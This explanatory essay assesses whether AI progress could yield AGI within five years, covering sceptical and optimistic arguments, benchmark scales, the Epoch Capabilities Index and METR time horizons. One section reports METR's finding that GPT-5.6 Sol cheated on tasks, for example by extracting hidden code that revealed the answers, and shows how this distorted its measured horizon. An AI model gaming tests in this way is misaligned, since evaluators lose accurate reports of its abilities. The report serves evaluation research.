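# Whether the recent rate of AI progress could reach AGI within five years

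## The argument from modest progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers, forecasters and AI companies expect it by about 2030, while others expect it to take decades. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI models have been improving and what that rate implies.

In a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued that the intelligence of AI models was rising only slowly. She considered GPT-4 a moderate improvement on GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, and OpenAI's later o3-mini a moderate improvement on GPT-4. She granted that the cost of running models was probably falling, or the computing power behind them rising, faster than Moore's law (the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years).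 But she saw no such pace in the models' intelligence, and no sign of a trend that would reach AGI in five years.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Compute* is the amount of calculation a model uses. Developers use *training compute* once, to set the billions of internal numbers that make up the model, and *inference compute* every time the model answers a question.

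For years, developers improved models mainly by using more training compute to train larger networks to predict text from more data. *Reasoning models*, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, are also trained with a form of *reinforcement learning*. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths puzzle, and the model writes out a chain of intermediate steps. If the final answer is right, the training procedure adjusts the model to make similar chains more likely. This process repeats many times. The training also lets a model make better use of inference compute, because it can work on a question for longer before its mistakes pile up. Since o3-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4 is not, the step between them includes a change of method.

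*Exponential growth* is growth by the same factor in every equal period. It can be slow. Bouchard herself remarks in a footnote that a data set growing by 1% a year is technically growing exponentially. The speed depends on the doubling time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) says that the length of software task that models can complete doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled every four months since. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 380 and the faster one by about 33,000.

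AGI has no agreed definition. Bouchard's demanding version requires a system to learn from as few examples as a human needs, match human reliability, handle unfamiliar problems as well as people do, and have original ideas. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who argued in March 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, uses the term to mean something like human-level or better performance on most cognitive tasks. He adds that if the test were reasoning better than almost all humans when given an hour, AGI would be more or less here already. People who agree about what existing models can do can therefore still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

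### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Capability gains over about two years have been modest.
2. The remaining distance to AGI is large.
3. At the recent rate, five years do not cover that distance.
4. Only a fast take-off would cover it (AI that improves AI, and so passes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years), and nothing shows that one is coming.

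If all four are true, there is no good reason to expect AGI within five years. Each depends on a different kind of fact.

A fair test would compare the best model at one date with the best model two years later, regardless of their names, on many kinds of work. The premise that gains have been modest would be true if the differences were small across the board. Bouchard's pairs of models fit this test badly because her two moderate steps cover very unequal stretches of time. GPT-4 came out only four months after ChatGPT, while o3-mini followed nearly two years after GPT-4. o3-mini was also a small, cheap model, and OpenAI had already announced results for the stronger o3. In another post, though, she compared GPT-3.5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, and still found only a modest overall difference, so her premise does not depend on o3-mini.

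Whether recent progress looks modest may depend on who is judging it. *The unseen acceleration* (2025), in the newsletter Transformer, relayed a report that OpenAI's improvements no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions the existing models already answered well enough. Over the same year, the length of software task that the best tested model could finish half the time rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Somebody who asks a chatbot for film recommendations will see almost no progress however good the models become. Ordinary users' impressions are therefore poor evidence that progress has been modest, though this does not show that gains were large outside software.

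Bouchard argued that AI is still far from AGI, pointing to scores below 5% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 and to the lack of any significant automation of human work. Her more basic argument, in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), is that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, which a large stock of slowly learned skills does not supply, and that making current systems bigger will not fix this. The premise is true if models continue to need far more examples than people do and if AGI requires more efficient learning than that. A system that learned an unfamiliar job from a few examples would be strong evidence against it. So would a system that did whole jobs well without learning the way people do, at least for anyone who defines AGI by the work it can do.

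Her view depends mostly on this premise, more than the talk of moderate steps suggests. In the same post she put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. In a comment that was on her profile by May 2026, Bouchard called AGI "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade", citing unsolved research problems. A trend with only two or three points could not justify odds this low, which require near-certainty that current methods lack something essential and that nobody will find it soon.

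A commenter on the forum disputed the second half of that. In 2018, the commenter wrote, it would have sounded absurd to predict that an approach found in an obscure paper or two would pass PhD qualifying exams in every field within seven years, yet it had happened. Bouchard replied that seven years of rapid progress had still not produced AGI, and that a lot of progress might not be enough. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the next seven years will suffice, but it does much less to support odds of a thousand to one against.

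The premise that five years is too little time depends on how far away AGI is relative to the recent pace of progress, and nobody has measured that ratio. If distance and progress could be measured in the same unit, checking the premise would be simple arithmetic. Suppose AGI is ten steps away, each as large as the average gain of a recent two-year span. Five years at the same pace would bring two and a half steps, so the pace would have to average four times its recent level. If AGI is two steps away, the recent pace would reach it in four years without any acceleration.

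Equal steps can also have very unequal effects. Todd gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes perhaps twenty actions. An AI agent (a model set up to carry out a chain of actions by itself) that gets each action right 90% of the time completes the booking about 12% of the time. At 99%, it completes the booking about 82% of the time. Wiblin similarly explains that coding agents suddenly became useful at the end of 2025 because the chance of error at each step had fallen low enough to make delegation worthwhile. A gain that looks moderate on one scale can therefore turn a tool that mostly fails into one that mostly works, so it is risky to extrapolate from how big past steps felt.

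**No fast take-off.** This premise contains two claims. The word "only" is too strong, because a new method could also raise the rate, as reasoning models arguably did. The claim about evidence is more serious. Bouchard observed that a take-off can lead *to* AGI only if the research that produces AGI does not itself require AGI, and if AI systems soon become able to do meaningful research on their own. She found the arguments for the first condition speculative, and the second condition implausible for models that could not play hangman. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and how much that in turn speeds up capabilities, would give direct evidence on whether such a take-off is likely.

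The dispute is also about the burden of proof. Bouchard wants positive evidence that a take-off is coming. In a March 2026 passage that Wiblin quotes, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government but was writing in a personal capacity, said that strong quantitative signs *against* transformative AI arriving soon had disappeared. He concluded that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends." This is weak support for short timelines, since fifteen-year forecasts may be consistent with the same trends, but it is enough to rebut a claim that the trends rule AGI out.

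### The case that the present rate suffices

Todd's case of March 2025 denies that any acceleration is necessary. In the same form, it runs:

1. Recent gains have been large, and their causes are known: more training compute, better algorithms, reinforcement learning on reasoning, longer thinking at the time of use, and agents.
2. Those causes will keep operating at similar strength until 2028, and perhaps until 2032.
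3. At that rate, models will by about 2028 have expert knowledge of every field, reason better than humans, and complete projects of several weeks on their own.
4. Such models would be AGI on many people's definitions, or would at least be good enough to speed up AI research.

Growth estimates support the premise about causes. Todd wrote that training compute for leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that better algorithms had roughly tripled what each unit of compute could achieve each year. Together, these give roughly twelvefold annual growth in *effective compute*. Effective compute rose about 300,000-fold between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), and Todd expected someone to achieve the same increase over GPT-4 by around 2028. A shortage of money, chips, electricity or data could make the premise false.

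The projection to 2028 is easier to challenge. Todd extended a trend in which AI went from software tasks of a few seconds in 2020 to tasks of almost an hour by 2024. The best objection, which Todd himself raised, is that reinforcement learning works where a program can check the answer quickly, while most professional work is ill-defined, drawn out and full of context. Models might therefore become superb at well-defined tasks and stay poor at the rest. If coding is half of an engineer's job and becomes ten times faster, the engineer's total output only about doubles. Todd's main answer was that task lengths keep growing, and that longer tasks demand more context and planning. This answer is weaker than it seems because, as Wiblin notes, those tasks are fairly cleanly specified software work. Evidence on whether models improve as quickly at ill-defined work as at well-defined work would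 settle the matter.

Todd thought that spending, chip production and the supply of researchers could not keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI would by then be capable enough to help overcome those limits, or progress would slow. He rated the two outcomes at about 50:50, and said that his own figure moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. In a June follow-up, 80,000 Hours (2025) conceded "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030". Todd's estimate is still far above Bouchard's, which is less than one in a thousand, but part of the gap comes from the difference in target. Todd was estimating the chance of AI with transformative effects, which need not learn as efficiently as a person.

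### The case that the rate will rise

Other writers expect the rate itself to change, which would make any projection from past steps too low. Their case also has four premises:

1. AI systems will take over AI research.
2. Companies will then be able to run far more automated researchers than there are human ones.
3. The extra research will improve AI faster than further improvements become harder to find.
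4. The rate of progress will therefore climb, soon enough to bring AGI within five years.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark defends the prediction that AI will automate AI research from end to end. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he describes his belief in the prediction as reluctant. The prediction would be false if AI took over the coding but people still chose the questions and judged the results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the argument that automated researchers would soon outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. It adds that better software could raise capabilities on existing hardware, without the wait for new chip factories.

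The third premise is the hardest to establish. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a condition in an economic model, where growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops from automated research outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. The simulation assumes this automation and does not predict when, or whether, AI will be able to do the research.

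Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that one start-up built around self-improving AI has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and that another plans to set its automated research system to work on its own designs first. The funding is evidence of what investors expect, but investors have been wrong about AI before. Measurements from inside a laboratory would be stronger evidence, and in November 2026 the evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

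The two cases are compatible, since steady progress could eventually lead to acceleration. Redwood Research, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), projected that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, and thought that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially around that point. On this view, the steady trend only has to continue until AI becomes a useful researcher. The same post treated the evidence from 2025 as a reason for somewhat longer timelines, so someone can expect eventual acceleration without reading every new model as a sign of it.

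### Which five years

A five-year window that starts in 2025 ends in 2030, but one that starts in late 2026 runs to late 2031. Bouchard set one of her predictions for 1 January 2030, which was little more than three years away by late 2026. Anyone who repeats "not within five years" each autumn is making a new and slightly bolder claim, because the window ends a year later. The later window also includes 2030 and 2031, when Todd expected compute growth to be running into its limits, so his assumption of a steady rate is weaker for those years.

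The "recent rate" also depends on when someone is writing. For a writer in early 2025, the previous two years began with GPT-4 and included only a few months of reasoning models. For a writer in late 2026, reasoning models and the agents built on them span almost all of the previous two years, so Bouchard's first premise could have been true when she wrote it and false eighteen months later.

By July 2026, informed disagreement had largely shifted from that premise to other questions. Wiblin listed four uncertainties that he thought divided people who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2028 from those who expect it in fifteen years or more. They were how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided; whether current models lack some crucial capability, such as learning from few examples; whether gains from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks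 spill over into work that no program can check; and whether a lack of compute would stall automated research. Only the third concerns the recent rate of progress, and it is about where the gains occurred rather than whether they were large.

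## How to measure the size of a step in capability

Whether a step in capability is modest depends on the scale, and Bouchard didn't name one when she called GPT-4 a moderate improvement on GPT-3.5. A commenter on her forum post pointed out that OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and that o3 had scored 4% about a year later. That is a tiny gain in percentage points, but it is also a fivefold improvement, well ahead of Moore's law. Bouchard replied that a person who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow is beating Moore's law too, and that what matters is whether the growth continues. Both had the numbers right, but neither gave a reason to prefer one scale to the other.

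### Percentage scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. This can hide differences in capability, because weak models all score 0% on very hard tasks and strong models all score close to 100% on very easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both probably ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The usable range can also be narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing alone earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%.

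The floor matters for Bouchard's argument. She correctly wrote that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly flat, but it would be flat whether the models had improved enormously or not at all, as long as none of them could yet solve the easiest puzzles.

Models also score near zero on new benchmarks because designers choose tasks that current models fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that the makers of two well-known benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, filtered their questions against the best language models of the time. METR, where most of that paper's authors worked, says in a note on the limits of its measurements (METR, 2026) that it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. A low score at launch therefore mainly reflects how the tasks were chosen.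 The same selection makes later gains look larger, since models soon learn to do tasks that were only just beyond them.

Bouchard replied that people find the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles easy, so a model's failure on them is informative regardless of when the benchmark came out. That is a good reason to believe there is a gap between people and models, but we can't tell from it how fast the gap is closing.

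Benchmarks have a maximum score, which makes it hard to compare models released two years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that scores get so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had this problem when it compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score had saturated before GPT-5 came out, so Epoch had to use a different set of tests for each step. It found dramatic gains in both steps, but because the tests differed, the results don't show which step was larger.

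### Log-odds

A common fix is to convert percentages into *log-odds*. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that gets 20% of tasks right has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, multiplying the odds by a given factor is a step of the same size wherever the model started.

When a model goes from 2% to 4%, its odds slightly more than double, from 2/98 (0.0204) to 4/96 (0.0417), and its log-odds rise by 0.71. A rise from 10% to 12% also adds two percentage points, but the odds only go from 0.111 to 0.136, and the log-odds rise by 0.20. A model that starts at 10% has to reach between 18% and 19% to match the log-odds gain from 2% to 4%.

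| Step in score | Percentage points | Factor by which the odds grow | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 19% | 9 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 2.11 | 0.75 |

Epoch AI cautioned about its own comparison that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. The last two rows show that, in log-odds, the first gain is more than three and a half times as large as the second.

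Using the log-odds scale is a choice, and the case for it rests on an assumption about where scores come from. Suppose that each model has some level of ability, each benchmark has some level of difficulty, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped *logistic curve* in the difference between the two. A given gain in ability then always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it adds many percentage points in the middle of the curve and few near either end.

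Log-odds are also unreliable for scores near 0%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model moves from 2% to 4% by getting two more answers right. The first of those accounts for more than half of the increase in log-odds, and it could be luck. At exactly 0% the log-odds are minus infinity, so the score can't place the model on the scale. The rise from 0.8% to 4% on ARC-AGI-2 was as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 84%. The step was big but poorly measured, and the commenter had a better case than Bouchard allowed.

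### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the logistic curve to place models on a common scale even if they never took the same tests. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, set out the method. The score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

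The slope, α, depends on how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so scores rise sharply over a narrow range of capability and α is large. If the tasks range from very easy to very hard, scores rise slowly. A gain in log-odds therefore can't be converted into a gain in capability without knowing the slope. A gain of 0.71 in log-odds means a capability gain of 0.71 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but only half as much on a benchmark with a slope of 2.

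Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They set every capability and difficulty to zero and every slope to one, then used least squares to adjust all of these numbers together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

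Scores from different benchmarks can be put on one scale because some models have taken more than one of the benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a harder one, and model C scores 88% on the harder one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A, although A and C have no test in common. The real procedure does this for all the models and benchmarks at once, and also estimates the slopes.

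The formula does not determine a zero point or a unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose both, as with the Celsius scale. The paper gives WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the gap between those two models. According to Epoch's list of included benchmarks, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models. Epoch repeats the whole fit as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

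Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This depends on the use of a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them. *General capability*, a forum post arguing that AI progress has no good vertical axis, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

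Even if the gaps are equal in capability, they need not be equal in usefulness, as Todd's hotel booking showed. When the index launched, Epoch found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete in METR's tests. At that rate, a gain of 10 points takes a model from ten-minute tasks to forty-minute ones, or from one-day tasks to four-day ones. An employer might reorganise a department because of the second change but barely notice the first.

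A single index of capability leaves some things out, but the formula of Ho and colleagues accounts for an average of about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index also omits price and speed, and the benchmarks behind it lean towards mathematics and reasoning and seldom resemble paid work. Developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks can raise the index without a matching gain elsewhere.

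### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with custom code for graphics chips took eight hours.

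The researchers then timed skilled professionals, whom they paid and who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody had completed a task, the researchers estimated its length.

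AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task and h and β are numbers that describe the model. This is the logistic curve again, with log h in the place of capability and log t in the place of difficulty. The main difference from the ECI is that difficulty comes from a stopwatch, while in the ECI it comes from the scores of other models.

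When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the *50% time horizon*. Solving the same equation for a success rate of 80% gives the *80% time horizon*, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 1, it should succeed at 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

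When β is 1, doubling the horizon also doubles the odds of success on every task. A model that improves from 2% to 4% on tasks of a given length has therefore roughly doubled its horizon, even though a gain of two percentage points looks small.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

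Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success rates fall roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the time a task takes humans increases. The logarithmic scale is therefore not arbitrary, though a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* thought it felt a bit circular to assume that log task length is the natural scale for competence and then find that competence rises in a straight line on it. The finding supports the logarithm as a measure of difficulty for these models, but it does not show that going from one hour to two is as valuable, or as hard for a developer to achieve, as going from one month to two.

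### Where the time horizon fails

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure it only as far as its tasks extend, and it is running out of long ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. It conceded in its *February 2026 progress report* that even the larger collection was nearly saturated.

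Close to that limit, the estimate depends heavily on choices in the analysis. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, although it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A logistic curve allows for hardly any failures on easy tasks, so the real failures had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it too far towards long tasks. In a separate check, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it had done very well on a few machine-learning problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained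 on those problems.

The stated margins are also wide. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. But much of this error affects all models alike, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks moves every estimate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single value. Over two years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a doubling time of four months multiplies it by 64. An error of a factor of two in either direction is too small to cancel out growth of that size, though it can easily reverse the order of two models released a few months apart.

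Another limit of time horizons is that they vary with the kind of work. METR applied the same method to other domains and found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that require a model to see and use a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is between five and seven doublings. If software and visual tasks improve at the same rate, the visual tasks trail by about two years with a doubling time of four months, and by three to four years with a doubling time of seven months. METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

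The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. METR's times come from people new to the task, so if the same ratio held generally, someone who already knew the project would finish a task that METR rates at eight hours in about half an hour to an hour and a half. METR also found that models did worse on its messier tasks, which are closer to ordinary jobs, than task length alone would predict.

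In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a number at all. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon then depended on what to do with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
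|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment is flawed. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is between four and five doublings, or roughly a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind Opus 4.6, which had come out months earlier, on the lowest value, and far ahead of every other model on the highest.

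METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement is sensible, but researchers who need the trend to interpret a measurement cannot then use the measurement to check whether the trend has continued.

### The AlphaGo objection

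Bouchard's more fundamental complaint is that today's benchmarks for language models measure narrow skills, so even a perfect time horizon shouldn't be taken as a measure of progress towards AGI. She compares them to the record of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which improved very quickly between 2014 and 2017 and beat the best human players. Its strength, measured as an *Elo rating*, probably rose faster than Moore's law, but nobody took the rating as a measure of progress towards AGI. She added that a later program, AlphaZero, made little difference to this argument by mastering chess and shogi as well as Go.

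Her argument has some mathematical support. In an Elo system, the chance that one player beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their ratings, much as a benchmark score in the ECI is a logistic function of capability minus difficulty. *General capability* points out that Elo ratings are meaningful as chances of winning, but that this meaning does not extend to anything except beating others. Ratings can form a tidy scale, fit the data well and rise rapidly even when they measure skill at a single board game.

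The two cases differ in breadth. AlphaGo could only play Go, so its rating could not predict its results on any other kind of test. For language models, a good result on one benchmark does predict good results on others. Epoch AI ranked models by their scores on each of 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median *rank correlation* was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

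Other analyses have produced similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. After removing the main dimension from its own data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the next most important one was what its title jokingly calls "Claudiness", which Ho and colleagues describe as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. These results would be very surprising if each benchmark measured a separate narrow skill, as Go ratings did.

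The correlation between benchmark scores may partly reflect the models' release dates, so it is unclear how much it proves. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates well with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer at school. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that span a long period. A fairer test would compare models of the same age and similar size. The same caution applies to the finding by Ho and colleagues that a model's estimated capability accounts for 85% of the variation in its log time horizon, since both have risen year after year.

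The correlation between benchmark scores also doesn't show what causes it. Scores might rise together because models are acquiring some general ability that helps with everything, or because developers are working simultaneously on mathematics, coding, science questions and the other things that benchmarks cover. Either cause would produce much the same correlations among existing tests. But if the cause is a general ability, models should also improve at tasks that no developer has trained for, whereas if it is developers' work on the tested subjects, they may not.

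The choice of benchmarks further limits the conclusion. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its single factor partly as a flaw in current testing, because it means many benchmarks measure the same thing. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one, and attributes the disagreement to tests and samples of models that were too uniform. A high rank correlation is also compatible with very low skill. Two tests can rank twenty models identically even if the best model scores 95% on one and 5% on the other. METR's figures for software and coffee-making show how large such differences can be.

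The AlphaGo objection therefore fails as Bouchard stated it, because today's measures cover many kinds of task and a model that improves on one usually improves on the rest, which was never true of a Go program. A narrower version still holds. A rise in the ECI or the time horizon is evidence of progress towards the quick learning Bouchard has in mind only if the tests require it, and few do so directly. The ARC-AGI puzzles come closest, but the first two versions are the only ones Epoch includes among the index's 59 benchmarks. A model could gain many points on the other 57 while still needing thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from three.

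## What changed in each two-year span

The premise that gains over about two years have been modest is the easiest of the four to check. The table compares the best public models at the start and end of each of three two-year spans, which begin with the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Span | Best models by ECI | ECI | 50% time horizon of the best tested model | Best ARC-AGI-2 score |
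|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 to Dec 2024 | GPT-3.5, then o1 | 113 to 142.7 (+30) | 36 seconds to 41 minutes (×68) | 0% to 0.8% |
| Mar 2023 to Mar 2025 | GPT-4, then Gemini 2.5 Pro | 126.2 to 144.6 (+18) | 3.5 minutes to 60 minutes (×17) | 0% to under 5% |
| Sep 2024 to Sep 2026 | o1-mini, then GPT-6 Astra | 136.6 to 166 (+29) | at most 41 minutes to at least 16 hours (×23 or more) | about 1% or less to at least 77% |

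Most of the index values are Epoch AI's as of 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, came out two days later. Its value of 166 comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which uses a newer edition of the index. In that edition, at least one other model's value is about a point higher. The index has no models from before 2023, so the value of 113 for GPT-3.5 (90% interval 105 to 118) is for its June 2023 update. The original GPT-3.5 was probably somewhat weaker, which would make the first gain larger.

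The model with the longest measured horizon is often not the one at the top of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the 60-minute horizon, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had the 16-hour one. The first row uses METR's original task set and the second uses the expanded one, so they are not strictly comparable. The 41 minutes in the last row was METR's best result at the end of 2024, so the best result in September was at most 41 minutes.

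On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 13 points above GPT-3.5, and o3-mini scores 15 points above GPT-4, so Bouchard was right that the two steps were about equally large. At Epoch's rough rate of one doubling in task length for every 5 points, they correspond to gains of about sixfold and eightfold. A sixfold gain could be called moderate, but the two gains multiply to about fiftyfold. Her other comparison, between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covers 32 points.

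### A flat year and two jumps

Almost all of the 18-point gain between March 2023 and March 2025 came in the second year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 at its release. Claude 3 Opus, the best model a year later, scored 126.5, a difference far smaller than the error in either score. By April 2024 the frontier had risen only 1.4 points. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for much longer than any model since. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

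But the dates of the span also make the sceptic's case look stronger. The span begins on the day GPT-4 was released, so it leaves out GPT-4's own 13-point jump. If it began one day earlier, when GPT-3.5 was the best model, the gain would be 32 points instead of 18.

The same thing happened in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on the index on September 11, at 130. OpenAI released o1-mini the next day, at 136.6, which moved the frontier further than the previous eighteen months had. A span that starts on September 11 and ends with GPT-6 Astra covers 36 points.

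A line fitted through many models depends less on any single release date. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 on. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. At those rates, models would gain about 12 points in two years without reasoning training and about 28 with it.

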